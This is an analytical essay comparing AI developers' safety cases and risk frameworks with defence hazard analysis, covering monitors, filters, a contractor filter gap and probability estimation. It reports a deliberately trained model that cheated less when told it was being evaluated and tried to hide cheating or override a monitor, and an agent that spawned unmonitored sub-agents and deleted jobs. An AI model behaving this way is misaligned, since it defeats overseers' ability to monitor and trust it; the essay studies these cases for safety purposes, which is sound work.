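Following this argument doesn't require understanding how the agent's neural network works, because the argument doesn't assume that the agent behaves well. But the argument is flawed if the checking program and the cut-off both read the same tank gauge. A stuck gauge would make both fail, which McDermid and colleagues would call a common-cause failure. If each protection failed independently once in 1,000 dangerous scripts, both would fail together once in a million. If the gauge is stuck for one script in 2,000, they will fail together about 500 times as often. More testing of the cut-off would not fix this, so the depot needs a second gauge.

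Mylius describes how to build a safety case for an AI system from an STPA. The top claim is that the system is safe to use in a certain context. The developer supports it with claims that the system prevents each loss, and supports each of these with claims that it prevents the hazards that could lead to that loss. Further claims cover the control actions, the ways each could be unsafe, and the causes, and the developer gives evidence that a safeguard deals with each cause. When a safeguard changes or an incident disproves an assumption, the developer can see which claims depended on it. Anthropic's policy calls for strong arguments but doesn't prescribe a structure like this.

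### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, covers reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such training run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI described that as an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each new level of capability.

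The guidelines combine technical protections with rules about who can stop a run. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the documentation has to cover three kinds of protection:

- training that discourages bad behaviour, including repairs to faulty exercises that a model could pass by cheating
- secure isolation of the model, which staff attack continually to find weaknesses, and records of its actions that nobody can alter
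- monitoring that catches known kinds of misbehaviour, with a deadline for staff to acknowledge each high-priority alert

If nobody acknowledges such an alert in time, the training run pauses automatically. Once the documentation is complete, someone from another team checks it for flaws and writes a dissent report with their findings and an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond. Several senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The company's internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, staff must be ready to pause every run that depends on it.

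IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants staff to be able to trace every later use of a misbehaving model, for example to generate training data or to score other models' answers, so that they can undo its effects. Shortly before the Chinese press covered the guidelines, OpenAI announced that it was pausing the training of its latest models because of reports that AI agents had reached sensitive areas and behaved unexpectedly.

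In STPA terms, several of these rules address particular unsafe control actions. The automatic pause deals with a manager who fails to stop a run or stops it too late, which was the problem in Mylius's first scenario. The pause doesn't guarantee a good decision, because it depends on whether somebody acknowledges the alert, and a hurried employee could do that without investigating. With the vetoes, one worried leader no longer has to persuade the others.

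In late September, OpenAI was reportedly still putting the recommendations into practice and expected to change them over the following weeks. The recommendations deserve some credit for covering a model before its release, since the July breach showed that it can already do damage then. But a plan for safety documentation falls far short of a safety case that an independent engineer has examined and accepted.

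### What safety engineers find missing

Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, worry that AI developers are borrowing the final document without doing the work that should come before it. In their account of traditional practice, the safety case is the last of eight steps. In the first five, engineers describe the system's surroundings, decide what it should do, look for hazards, set safety requirements, and check that those requirements deal with all the hazards. A company that releases a general-purpose model can't do this properly, because it doesn't know how people will use the model. The next two steps, specifying how the system works and verifying that it meets the requirements, are also difficult, because nobody understands neural networks well enough. A safety case for such a model therefore has little earlier work to rely on.

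Bloomfield and Rushby see three ways for AI assurance to go wrong. It may address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to explain its conclusions to the public. On the choice of risks, they think developers draw the system's boundaries too narrowly around the algorithm, leaving out the people who use it and the infrastructure that delivers it. A faulty update to a model used worldwide could cause great harm even without an attacker. Small harms can also become intolerable when the same model repeats them millions of times. They would like developers to work through some representative uses in detail, including ordinary ones.

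They write that weak methods such as random testing and red-teaming give very low confidence, and that putting more effort into them won't produce the reliability that a critical system needs. They recommend surrounding the model with guards, which are separate, simpler programs that engineers can verify thoroughly. The program that checks the fuel depot's scripts is one such guard. Similarly, a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow can show whether a nuclear reactor is within safe limits, though they give little detail about what is happening in the core.

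In early 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby complained that the frameworks they had examined didn't mention such arrangements and mostly relied on adjusting the model. That is less true now, since OpenAI's guidelines call for isolation and monitoring, and Anthropic's policy lists filters and vetted access. But neither fully meets Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, because a filter that is itself a neural network is about as hard to verify as the model it guards. Guards also work best where the limits are easy to state. It is easy to write a program that checks that a tank is no more than 90 per cent full, but much harder to write one that recognises every answer that would help someone make a weapon.

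In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare safety cases written by AI safety researchers with those in established industries, where the method goes back to British nuclear power in 1965. They object mainly to the timing. Most of the AI safety cases come at the end of development, as arguments that a model is safe to release because tests didn't find a dangerous ability. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and the bird-strike test before approval is only one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to start before training, for instance with the decision about whether to remove material on weapons from the data, and to continue until the developer retires the model.

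They also found some more technical faults. One published template uses test results to support the claim that a model poses no risk of new cyberattacks, but gives no argument that those results are sufficient. Another paper proposes using arguments about an organisation's safety culture only for weaker models. Feakins and colleagues think the organisation around a model matters more when the model is more capable and less transparent. Mylius's example of a security team without the authority to shut down an agent suggests they are right.

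Feakins and colleagues add that developers who drop most of the established method also lose their main reason for using safety cases, which is that the method has worked elsewhere. That follows, but it doesn't show that the full method would work for AI. Aircraft engineers know which design decisions make an engine safer, because they understand why engines fail and have decades of accident reports. AI developers often can't say which training decisions make a model safer. A complete record of those decisions would help investigators after an accident, but it might do little to show beforehand that the model is safe.

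Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, makes a similar point from inside the field. Long is a doctoral student in safety assurance at the University of York, where Feakins, Habli, Morgan and McDermid also work, so this is a disagreement within one research community. An engineer must first draw a boundary around the system. If it is too small, the engineer will miss some risks, and if it is too large, the engineer becomes responsible for things that nobody on the project can control. The usual methods also assume a defined setting and mostly deal with intended use. Long argues that anyone applying them to a very capable AI system soon runs into unsolved scientific problems. These are the problems that researchers study in agent foundations, the theory of what it means for something to pursue goals.

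### Arguing towards the wanted conclusion

People who write a safety case already know what it has to conclude, and they may have a launch date to meet. Bloomfield and Rushby call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards in assurance. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise for approving a decision already made.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's own method, Assurance 2.0, a reviewer can attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any claim, argument or piece of evidence. At the fuel depot, one defeater would be that both protections might depend on the same gauge. The team writing the safety argument must either refute each defeater or list it openly as a remaining risk, and they keep the refuted ones on file so that later reviewers can see how they were answered. Arguments must also be strict enough that if all the supporting claims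 are true, the main claim must be true.

Reviewers also ask how much a test result should change their minds, and whether they would have seen the same result if the claim were false. Suppose a developer thinks its filter is equally likely to be good enough or not, and outsiders attack it for a day without breaking it. If a good filter would survive that day 95 per cent of the time and a bad one 60 per cent, the developer's confidence should rise only from 50 to 61 per cent. If the outsiders had a month, and a good filter would still survive 95 per cent of the time but a bad one only 5 per cent, its confidence should rise to 95 per cent. A careless safety case could describe both results simply as passing an outside attack test.

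Another remedy is a counter-case, which argues for the opposite conclusion. OpenAI's dissent report applies the same idea. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical of a related proposal that regulators review a "risk case" alongside the safety case. They point out that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. Their objection is a good reason not to present the risk case as established practice, but it is weaker as an argument against asking a colleague to look for mistakes.

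The effect of a dissent report depends on who writes it and what happens next. McDermid and colleagues note that established industries generally require more independent scrutiny as the potential for harm increases. An OpenAI dissent report is written by someone on a different team who still works for the company. But the two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about security were also insiders, and they were right. If they had given their warning in a dissent report, the guidelines would at least have entitled them to a response.

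### How much risk may remain

STPA helps developers identify what could go wrong, but not decide when they have done enough about it. Some causes will remain after any realistic amount of work, and STPA has no scale for comparing them. A safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe, but someone has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable before the argument can succeed or fail.

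Like Campos and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby see this as a political decision. They think it depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. They mention an estimate that people are about 100 times less willing to accept deaths from self-driving cars than deaths caused by human drivers. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety led the safety regulator to publish its reasoning about which risks are tolerable. AI has no equivalent that developers could cite in a safety case.

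McDermid and colleagues found the same problem in an early version of Google DeepMind's framework, which called for a safety case to keep the number of incidents below a set level. For the worst harms, any number above zero seems too high. The researchers suggest counting each time a safeguard has to intervene as an incident. A developer could then set a limit on events that happen often enough to count, while further safeguards remain in place. It would still have to decide how many such events to allow, which would depend on how often the remaining safeguards might fail together.

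Feakins and colleagues propose using a British rule under which the owner of a risk must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The owner may stop when the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model will contribute to an attack that kills 10,000 people, an average of one death a year. A new safeguard would halve that chance. If regulators value preventing a death at $10 million, and treat a cost above ten times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, the developer must be willing to spend up to 0.5 × $10 million × 10 = $50 million a year on the safeguard. If the chance is really one in a million, the limit falls to $500,000.

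The rule therefore needs an estimated probability after all, as well as a decision about how much a life is worth. It also fails for human extinction, the case for which Feakins and colleagues recommend it. They observe that the severity of extinction would seem to be infinite, and suggest that the rule avoids this problem. But if the harm were infinite, even a tiny reduction in its probability would be worth any amount of money, so no cost would be disproportionate.

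## Whether a capability level can stand in for severity and probability

AI developers use a capability threshold to turn an assessment of a model into a decision about how much protection it needs. A risk matrix has much the same role in a defence program, but it takes two inputs, the severity of a mishap and its probability, while a threshold takes only what the model can do. Capability is an incomplete substitute for those two inputs. It partly determines how severe the harm could be, but the probability of harm depends heavily on who can use the model and whether the safeguards work. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months one of its main safeguards had not worked for tens of thousands of people.

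### The two methods side by side

Most parts of the defence method have some counterpart in a frontier AI framework. The main example in the table is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| MIL-STD-882E | Frontier AI framework | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Threat model: a way that a model could contribute to a catastrophe | Partial |
| Severity category, 1 to 4 | Definition of the harm the framework covers | Partial |
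| Probability level, A to F | Results of capability tests | Gap |
| Risk assessment code, such as 1D | Threshold reached or not reached | Partial |
| Safeguards in a fixed order of preference | List of safeguards, or an argument that they suffice | Gap |
| Hazard tracking record, always open | Risk Report every three to six months | Partial |
| Remaining risk | Remaining risk | Exact in meaning |
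| Formal acceptance of each risk before exposure | Executives' approval of releases and Risk Reports | Partial |

A hazard is a condition, while a threat model is a whole sequence of events that can include someone's intent. The standard's definition of a mishap excludes deliberate misuse, but an analyst could widen it to include misuse. Rodriguez noted that the drafters widened it in 2012 to include environmental damage from planned events. Coverage is the larger difference. A defence team has to look for every hazard its system might have, whereas Anthropic assesses a short list of priority threats. Cyberattacks were not on that list in August 2026, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found odd (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

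A capability level can only partly stand in for severity, because a framework defines one large harm and doesn't grade the smaller ones. It can't stand in for probability at all, because a test score measures how well a model performs, not how often anything will go wrong.

A risk assessment code applies to a hazard together with its safeguards, so better safeguards can improve the code, as the new charger did for the drone agency. A threshold rating applies to the model alone, so filters can't lower it, and it most resembles the initial risk that a defence program records before taking any steps to reduce that risk. The rating can also change because the threshold is redefined, even if the model and the danger stay the same. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that can substitute for scarce experts. According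 to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company wrote in August that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold.

Anthropic's verbal ratings are closer to a risk level because they take safeguards into account. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as low "with substantial uncertainty" and its three other priority threats as very low. Mowshowitz pointed out that nothing strictly defines the difference between very low, low and medium. Readers therefore can't check these ratings or tell whether two companies mean the same thing by them.

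Developers' frameworks don't rank safeguards in order of preference. For biological weapons, 882E's order would begin with removing the ability, perhaps by leaving certain material out of the training data. Training the model to refuse would come next, then filters, then alerts to staff, and finally usage rules and vetting. In February, Anthropic listed filters, attack tests, the vetting of exempt users and controls against theft, but did not rank them. A developer may have a good reason to keep the ability, since a model with little knowledge of pathogens is also of little use to vaccine researchers. Under 882E, it would have to record that reason next to the rejected option.

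The hazard tracking record and the Risk Report both cover the danger, the safeguards and the evidence that the safeguards work. But the record follows each hazard from day to day, while the Risk Report describes the whole company on a single date, up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, for example, describes how the company retrained the biology filter on its Fable 5 model to block far fewer harmless requests, and verified that it still generally blocks harmful ones. In a defence program, that change would get an entry in the record and, if it altered the risk, a new risk acceptance. Anthropic explained the change on its website, which is more than a defence program would normally tell the public.

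The two methods agree most closely on remaining risk. Anthropic defines it as "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations", which a defence engineer would accept. But Anthropic also considers marginal risk, which depends on the risk other developers' models already pose. The defence matrix doesn't make that comparison, so it rates a fuel leak the same whether or not another manufacturer's aircraft leaks too.

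Approving a Risk Report resembles accepting risk in defence, in that named executives have to agree. However, a Risk Report covers models that the public is already using, whereas defence acceptance comes before exposure to the risk.

### From capability to harm

A model that can help someone make a weapon does no harm by itself. Somebody has to want the weapon and try to make it. They need access to the model, whether as a customer, a contractor or a thief. They have to get past its safeguards, and then, with whatever help it gives them, they have to succeed in making and using the weapon. The probability of harm from one possible attacker is the product of these links:

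P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(access) × P(safeguards fail) × P(success)

Each probability assumes that the earlier links have held. A capability test bears mainly on the last one, specifically on how much the model's help raises the chance of success. Capability is a precondition because a model that can't help contributes nothing to the harm, whatever the other figures are. But even when a model can help a great deal, its contribution may be tiny or very large, and the test can't be used to tell which.

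| Link | Capability threshold | Rest of a developer's framework | MIL-STD-882E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tries | Assumes an attacker with a given level of skill | Threat intelligence on real users | Little, because mishaps are unintentional |
| They get access | Nothing | Access limits, vetting, protection of weights | Users, interfaces and conditions of use |
| The safeguards fail | Nothing | Attack tests, bug bounties, monitoring | Verification of each safeguard, and a new rating when one changes |
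| They succeed | Tests of how much the model helps | Expert judgement about the remaining steps | Severity of the result, with frequency data where they exist |

The risk models that Campos and colleagues propose would cover all four links, whereas STPA assumes that an attempt occurs and concentrates on access and safeguards.

McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, describes five cases from an Anthropic report in which users got around the company's regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. Some of the work may have been gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more dangerous. Anthropic blocked the accounts. A test of the model's knowledge of biology would not have revealed that people were attempting this research or that they had gained access to the model.

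One could defend capability as a proxy by arguing that the links aren't independent. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gave rough probabilities for three unlikely events that would have to occur before a novel weapon caused a catastrophe: a well-resourced group attempts to design one, the attempt succeeds, and somebody uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Mowshowitz objected that the chance of success must depend on how much the AI helps, and that more groups would try if they expected to succeed. A very capable model might also help its user get around another model's safeguards. If capability makes several links more likely at once, it is a better guide to risk than one would expect from its single place in the formula.

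A model's capability level doesn't measure the probability of harm, even if the two tend to rise together, because developers also respond to capability. When a model crosses a threshold, they add filters and restrict access, so a stronger model can pose less risk than a weaker one.

The chain of events is different when the danger is a misaligned model. The model needs a harmful aim, a position from which it can do damage, and a way to evade monitoring, but nobody outside the company has to attempt anything. Anthropic acknowledged in February that the likelihood of sabotage depends on how people use its models as well as on what the models can do. The company would consider sabotage very unlikely from unreliable models whose work people review closely, but highly plausible if models routinely did senior technical work with very little oversight.

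### Where the severity scale runs out

The defence standard is much less useful for judging the size of a catastrophe, because its top severity category starts far below the threshold for catastrophe in AI frameworks and laws.

| Source | Smallest harm at the top of the scale, or in scope |
|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E, category 1 | One death, or a loss of $10 million |
| California's SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
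| OpenAI's framework | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold | An event comparable to COVID-19 |

Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning in its own policy. It addresses the definition in SB 53, a state law on the transparency of frontier AI developers, in a separate compliance document.

In the August Risk Report, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic estimated that a 1 per cent yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected losses of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Such an event would then cost tens of trillions, at least a million times the $10 million threshold for a category 1 mishap. The defence standard's thresholds rise tenfold at each step, from $100,000 to $1 million to $10 million, so extending them to $10 trillion would take six more categories.

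Without more severity categories, very different dangers get the same code. With the new charger, the drone agency's charging-room fire was rated 1D because it could kill somebody but was unlikely. A pandemic with the same probability would also be 1D, and an official of the same rank could accept the risk. That would be hard to defend, and a program could ask for approval to add categories. It would be harder to decide how improbable a harm in each new category must be for the risk to be accepted.

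Frameworks have the opposite fault of leaving out harms below their severity threshold. An incident in which a model contributed to 40 deaths could fall below the thresholds in SB 53 and would fall far below OpenAI's. OpenAI's two capability levels don't cover these smaller harms, since both concern the same severe harm. The companies have other policies for ordinary harms, such as usage rules, but the capability levels don't rank or count those harms.

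### Why a "low" catastrophic risk is not Low

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* rates none of its four threats above "low". That rating would be impossible in the standard defence matrix, where a catastrophic hazard stays at Medium or above until it is eliminated. A developer that relies on filters hasn't eliminated the hazard, because the model still has the capability.

A catastrophic risk that a developer calls "low" is at least Medium in defence terms. It is Serious if the probability is between one in a million and one in 1,000, a range that includes one in 10,000, which many people would call low. The two uses of "low" don't exactly contradict each other, because developers mostly mean that something is unlikely, while defence engineers mean that it would do little harm even if it happened.

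A program manager can accept both Medium and Low risks, so the floor matters less than it may appear. Under the Air Force's local matrix at Arnold, a catastrophic but improbable hazard would be rated Low. The important boundary is between Medium and Serious, and a developer that gives no probability hasn't shown which side its risk falls on.

It would also have to state an exposure. Anthropic's contractors had 133 million exchanges with its models while the filters were off. Suppose each exchange had a one in a billion chance of leading to a deadly attack, a figure invented for illustration. Measured per exchange, the hazard is 1E, or Medium. Over all 133 million exchanges, the expected number of attacks is 0.133, which gives about a 12 per cent chance of at least one and makes the hazard 1A, or High.

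### Biological weapons assistance under both methods

The relevant threshold in Anthropic's policy covers non-novel weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 its stronger ASL-3 protections, including filters that check conversations in real time. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4 had only refusal training and channels for reporting problems. Anthropic sensibly assigned protections according to each model's capability. With the protections in place, the company rated the risk as "very low but not negligible".

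A defence analyst would describe the hazard as public access to a model that can help with biological weapons, and the mishap as the release of a weapon that kills people, which is severity category 1. There are no past attacks from which to calculate a rate, so the analyst would have to choose a qualitative probability level and record why.

The standard's usual alternative for software doesn't work here. A chatbot that only gives advice controls no hardware, so it would probably be in control category 4, with a criticality index of 3. The fuel depot's agent, which could overfill a tank, had an index of 1. The category is meant for an operator who is trying to avoid a mishap, but a terrorist would use the chatbot to cause one. Anthropic's threshold handles this better because it is based on what such a person lacks and whether the model can supply it.

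Up to this point, the developer's method looks at least as good, but it has a weakness in how the safeguards were applied. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had this access and that the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations. They generated the 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each.

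A flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic had planned in May 2025 for stronger filters to check conversations afterwards for signs that someone had got past the first ones, but the flag also kept this traffic from every review mechanism. This was a common-cause failure, like the stuck gauge at the fuel depot.

The contractors also received less scrutiny than other users exempt from the filters. Anthropic listed manual vetting of exempt users among its safeguards, but outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have stopped even unsophisticated attackers. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

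After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message a person had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams on the same platforms | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

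Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served either a harmful or a legitimate purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

That is probably right, but the review is weaker evidence for it than the totals make it seem. If 35 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been harmful, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 1 in 20 chance of missing them all. Anthropic also thought an attacker might have taken the red-teaming role. As for the short conversations, Mowshowitz argued that someone stuck on a single problem might need only one good answer.

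Anthropic has since changed its rating for February from very low to low. It also wrote that, given the discovery, it now considers other, similar problems more likely. In an earlier, similar case reported by The Next Web, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. The flaw stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them the contractors could reach Mythos Preview, one of the most capable models, without the filters that block biological requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026, contained it within 90 minutes, and found that nobody had taken model weights or customer data.

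None of this changed the models' capability. They would have scored the same on a biology test the day before Anthropic fixed the flag and the day after.

### What a hazard record would have required

The table shows how a defence program might have recorded the hazard, assuming that its analysts first rated an attack as remote.

| Field | First release, May 2025 | After the discovery, April 2026 |
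|---|---|---|
| Ways to reach the model | Public products, business customers, staff, contractors | The same, with the contractors' route marked as unprotected |
| Safeguards | Filters, later checks of conversations, vetting of exempt users | Filters and later checks missing on one route for eleven months |
| Verification | A harmless test request that should trigger the filter, sent by every route | The same test again, and a search for other flags that switch off protection |
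| Risk | 1D, Serious | Provisionally 1C, High, until the transcript review is complete |
| Acceptance | Before first use | Before contractors continue |
| Status | Open | Open |

The verification row matters most. A program has to show that a safeguard is in place and that it works. A single test request from a contractor's account would probably have revealed the gap on the first day, provided somebody had listed the contractors as a way to reach the model. Anthropic admitted that in February it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and a defence team could have made the same mistake. MIL-STD-882E does call for examining interfaces and conditions of use, which should prompt the team to ask who else can log in.

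The discovery would also have made the first acceptance out of date, because the official had accepted the risk of a model whose filters covered everyone. Someone would have had to rate and accept the risk of this different configuration before contractors went back to work. After a reassuring review, the rating might well have returned to 1D. Level D is so wide that the risk could have risen a hundredfold without changing the rating. The record would still have shown which safeguard had failed and for how long.

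Anthropic's policy deals with such a failure more slowly. The company must report noteworthy departures from its described safeguards, but generally not until the next Risk Report. It must publish a separate analysis between reports if it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but a failed safeguard does not trigger this requirement. The public learned about the gap on 14 August, about four months after it ended. Anthropic still listed the same version of the policy as current on 2 December.

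The defence standard compares less well on public disclosure. Only the government and the contractor can see a hazard record, whereas Anthropic published an embarrassing failure, partly so that other developers would check for the same gap. According to The Next Web, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic also proposed requiring developers to tell the government about critical safety incidents soon after they occur. The law's definition of an incident would determine whether this requirement covered a missing filter with no known misuse.

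### Theft, internal use and the total

Developers' frameworks explicitly cover the theft of model weights, which the defence matrix hardly covers at all. A thief can run the model without the developer's filters, so after a theft, capability comes much closer to determining the whole risk. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's protection of its weights in August still left attacks by nation states out of scope. An analyst using 882E would have to choose to include the thief in the system, because theft is deliberate and the damage happens somewhere else.

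Hazard analysis has the advantage when a model is used inside the company that built it. In one case from the August report, an Anthropic employee whose AI use nobody was monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started others, which ran unmonitored and without asking for permission. Staff noticed only because it deleted some other jobs, apparently by accident. The same model might have been harmless in a chat window. A defence engineer would have put these agents in the autonomous category, since nothing could reliably stop their mistakes from causing damage.

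Neither method handles total risk well. The defence matrix rates hazards one at a time, so a system with 500 catastrophic hazards, each with a probability just under one in a million, would have 500 Medium entries. Its overall chance of a catastrophe would be nearly 1 in 2,000, which is Serious. Anthropic's policy does require an overall assessment of risk. In February, though, Anthropic observed that each of its four risks was low and concluded that continued development was worthwhile, without giving a combined figure. Readers can't calculate one because the individual risks are described in words.

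### Evidence that capability tracks risk

Misuse reports are the obvious evidence to turn to, because counting catastrophes won't settle the question. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and assesses how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of each attacker's work. Across these cases, attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which differ widely in ability. The cases are not enough to show whether risk rises with capability, because the number involving each model depends partly on how many people use it, and Anthropic can describe only the misuse it detected.

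A fair test would compare models of different ability that have similar users and the same safeguards, and would count cases of serious misuse per million users. If two models had a million users each, with five cases on one and ten on the other, chance could easily explain the difference. At the same rates, ten million users each would produce 50 and 100 cases, a difference that chance could not easily explain. Developers have these figures, but they would need to agree on what counts as a case and publish the number of users alongside the number of cases.

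Experiments could test the last link directly. Researchers would give volunteers harmless tasks that resemble the difficult steps in making a weapon, and compare models with low, middling and high scores, with filters on and off. The choice of measure would matter, because Mowshowitz was not much worried by a study, cited by Anthropic, in which 2025 models improved people's performance by a factor of 1.42. He was more concerned about models that let people do something they could not have done otherwise. If completion rates rose steadily with test scores, a threshold on the score would be meaningful. If they stayed flat and then jumped, developers would need to find the jump, and they would learn little from a model just below it.

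Developers could also test this by having two teams predict the number of serious misuse cases before each release, one from capability scores alone and the other from the scores together with data on access, attempts and filter failures. If the first team did as well as the second over several releases, capability would be an adequate proxy for ordinary purposes. The eleven months without filters suggest that it wouldn't be. Capable models were open to 50,000 people, and the review found no clear misuse, presumably because hardly any of them were trying. An estimate from capability alone would not have accounted for how few people were trying, or for a single contractor who was.

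## Whether the probability of a catastrophe can be estimated

A defence analyst would have to describe the probability of an AI catastrophe in words, because there are no past ones to count. Some researchers think developers should still build numerical estimates from whatever parts they can measure. Others warn that an estimate of a very small probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it.

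### Events too rare to count

If a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Testers who see no failures can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any p for which this chance is below 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for a small p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a million trials, testers need about three million trials without a failure.

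A developer could send a model three million prompts, but they might not be independent trials. If the prompts are variations on 300 questions, and the model treats every variation of a question alike, the developer has 300 independent trials and can only bound the failure rate at 1 in 100. The developer can't run trials of a catastrophe. Bounding its yearly probability at 1 in 1,000 by observation alone would take 3,000 years without a catastrophe, under unchanged conditions.

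Developers change their AI models often. A developer that ran 10,000 realistic trials a day and replaced its model after 60 days would collect 600,000 trials, enough for a bound of 5 in a million. It would then have to start again, or argue that the new model is similar enough for the old one's results to apply. Anthropic makes this kind of argument in its August 2026 Risk Report, which treats experience with earlier models as evidence that hidden misalignment is unlikely in the current ones.

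Evidence from ordinary use has similar limits. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low, although it found some of the supporting claims weak. METR based this judgment partly on the model's weeks of use without a major incident. Six weeks without a major incident would only rule out a rate above one every two weeks. The same record supports a much lower limit on the rate per conversation, but only for harms that appear quickly. If a model had hidden a flaw in its successor's training data, for example, the first six weeks would still pass without a major incident.

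In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, an Anthropic speaker acknowledged that AI safety doesn't yet have the rigorous methods, grounded in decades of frequency statistics, that "safety case" tends to imply in other fields. So when the company wrote about 60 pages on why it thought the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was very low, it called the document a risk report.

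### Tests that attackers and models can react to

If a filter stops 99 per cent of 10,000 test prompts, 100 still get through, and an attacker who finds one of them can reuse it repeatedly or post it online. The 1 per cent failure rate is an average over prompts that the testers chose, so it doesn't predict how often a determined attacker will succeed.

The model may also behave differently in a test. Mowshowitz recounts that Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to maximise its reward by any means, including cheating. On the ImpossibleCode programming tasks, this version cheated significantly less when the instructions described the tasks as an evaluation of cheating. It often wrote in its reasoning that it was holding back because the evaluation called for honest behaviour. Before this training, the same change in instructions made no significant difference to the model.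 When testers said they would check for cheating, the trained version often tried to hide its cheating or override the monitor.

Anthropic deliberately made this model cheat, so the experiment is evidence that such behaviour can happen, but not of how often it happens in ordinary models. It also shows why more tests may not help. Three million trials that a model recognises as tests bound its failure rate only for situations it recognises as tests. If it mistakes one trial in ten for real use, only 300,000 trials are relevant to real use, and the bound rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. The testers also have no sure way to tell which trials those were.

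### Two risks in the wrong order

A risk matrix can discard the information that matters even when analysts have good figures for severity and probability. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (*Risk Analysis*, 2008), Tony Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than a tenth. It gives many very different risks the same rating, and sometimes gives the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

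The matrix in MIL-STD-882E can do this too, as two invented hazards show.

| | Hazard X | Hazard Y |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from the mishap | $1 million | $9 million |
| Probability over the system's life | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Risk assessment code | 2C | 2D |
| Risk level | Serious | Medium |
| Expected loss | $2,000 | $7,500 |

Hazard X gets the more urgent rating, although the expected loss from Y is almost four times as large. Y's probability falls just below the boundary between two levels, while its loss is near the top of its severity category, and the matrix accounts for neither fact. Program managers who especially want to avoid large losses would have even more reason to deal with Y first.

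Cox found that such errors are worst when more severe hazards tend to be less likely. In that case, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. Catastrophic AI risks probably fit this pattern. Cox also noted that people have to judge the inputs subjectively, so two careful analysts can give the same hazard opposite ratings. In 2014, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel showed that the ranking of hazards can also depend on how wide the bands are and which way the scale runs.

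These faults matter more when a program uses the matrix's ratings to decide where to spend its safety budget than when it uses the matrix only to decide which official must look at a hazard. An AI developer that adopted the matrix without numerical estimates would have the same faults in its ratings and still not know the probability of a catastrophe.

### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

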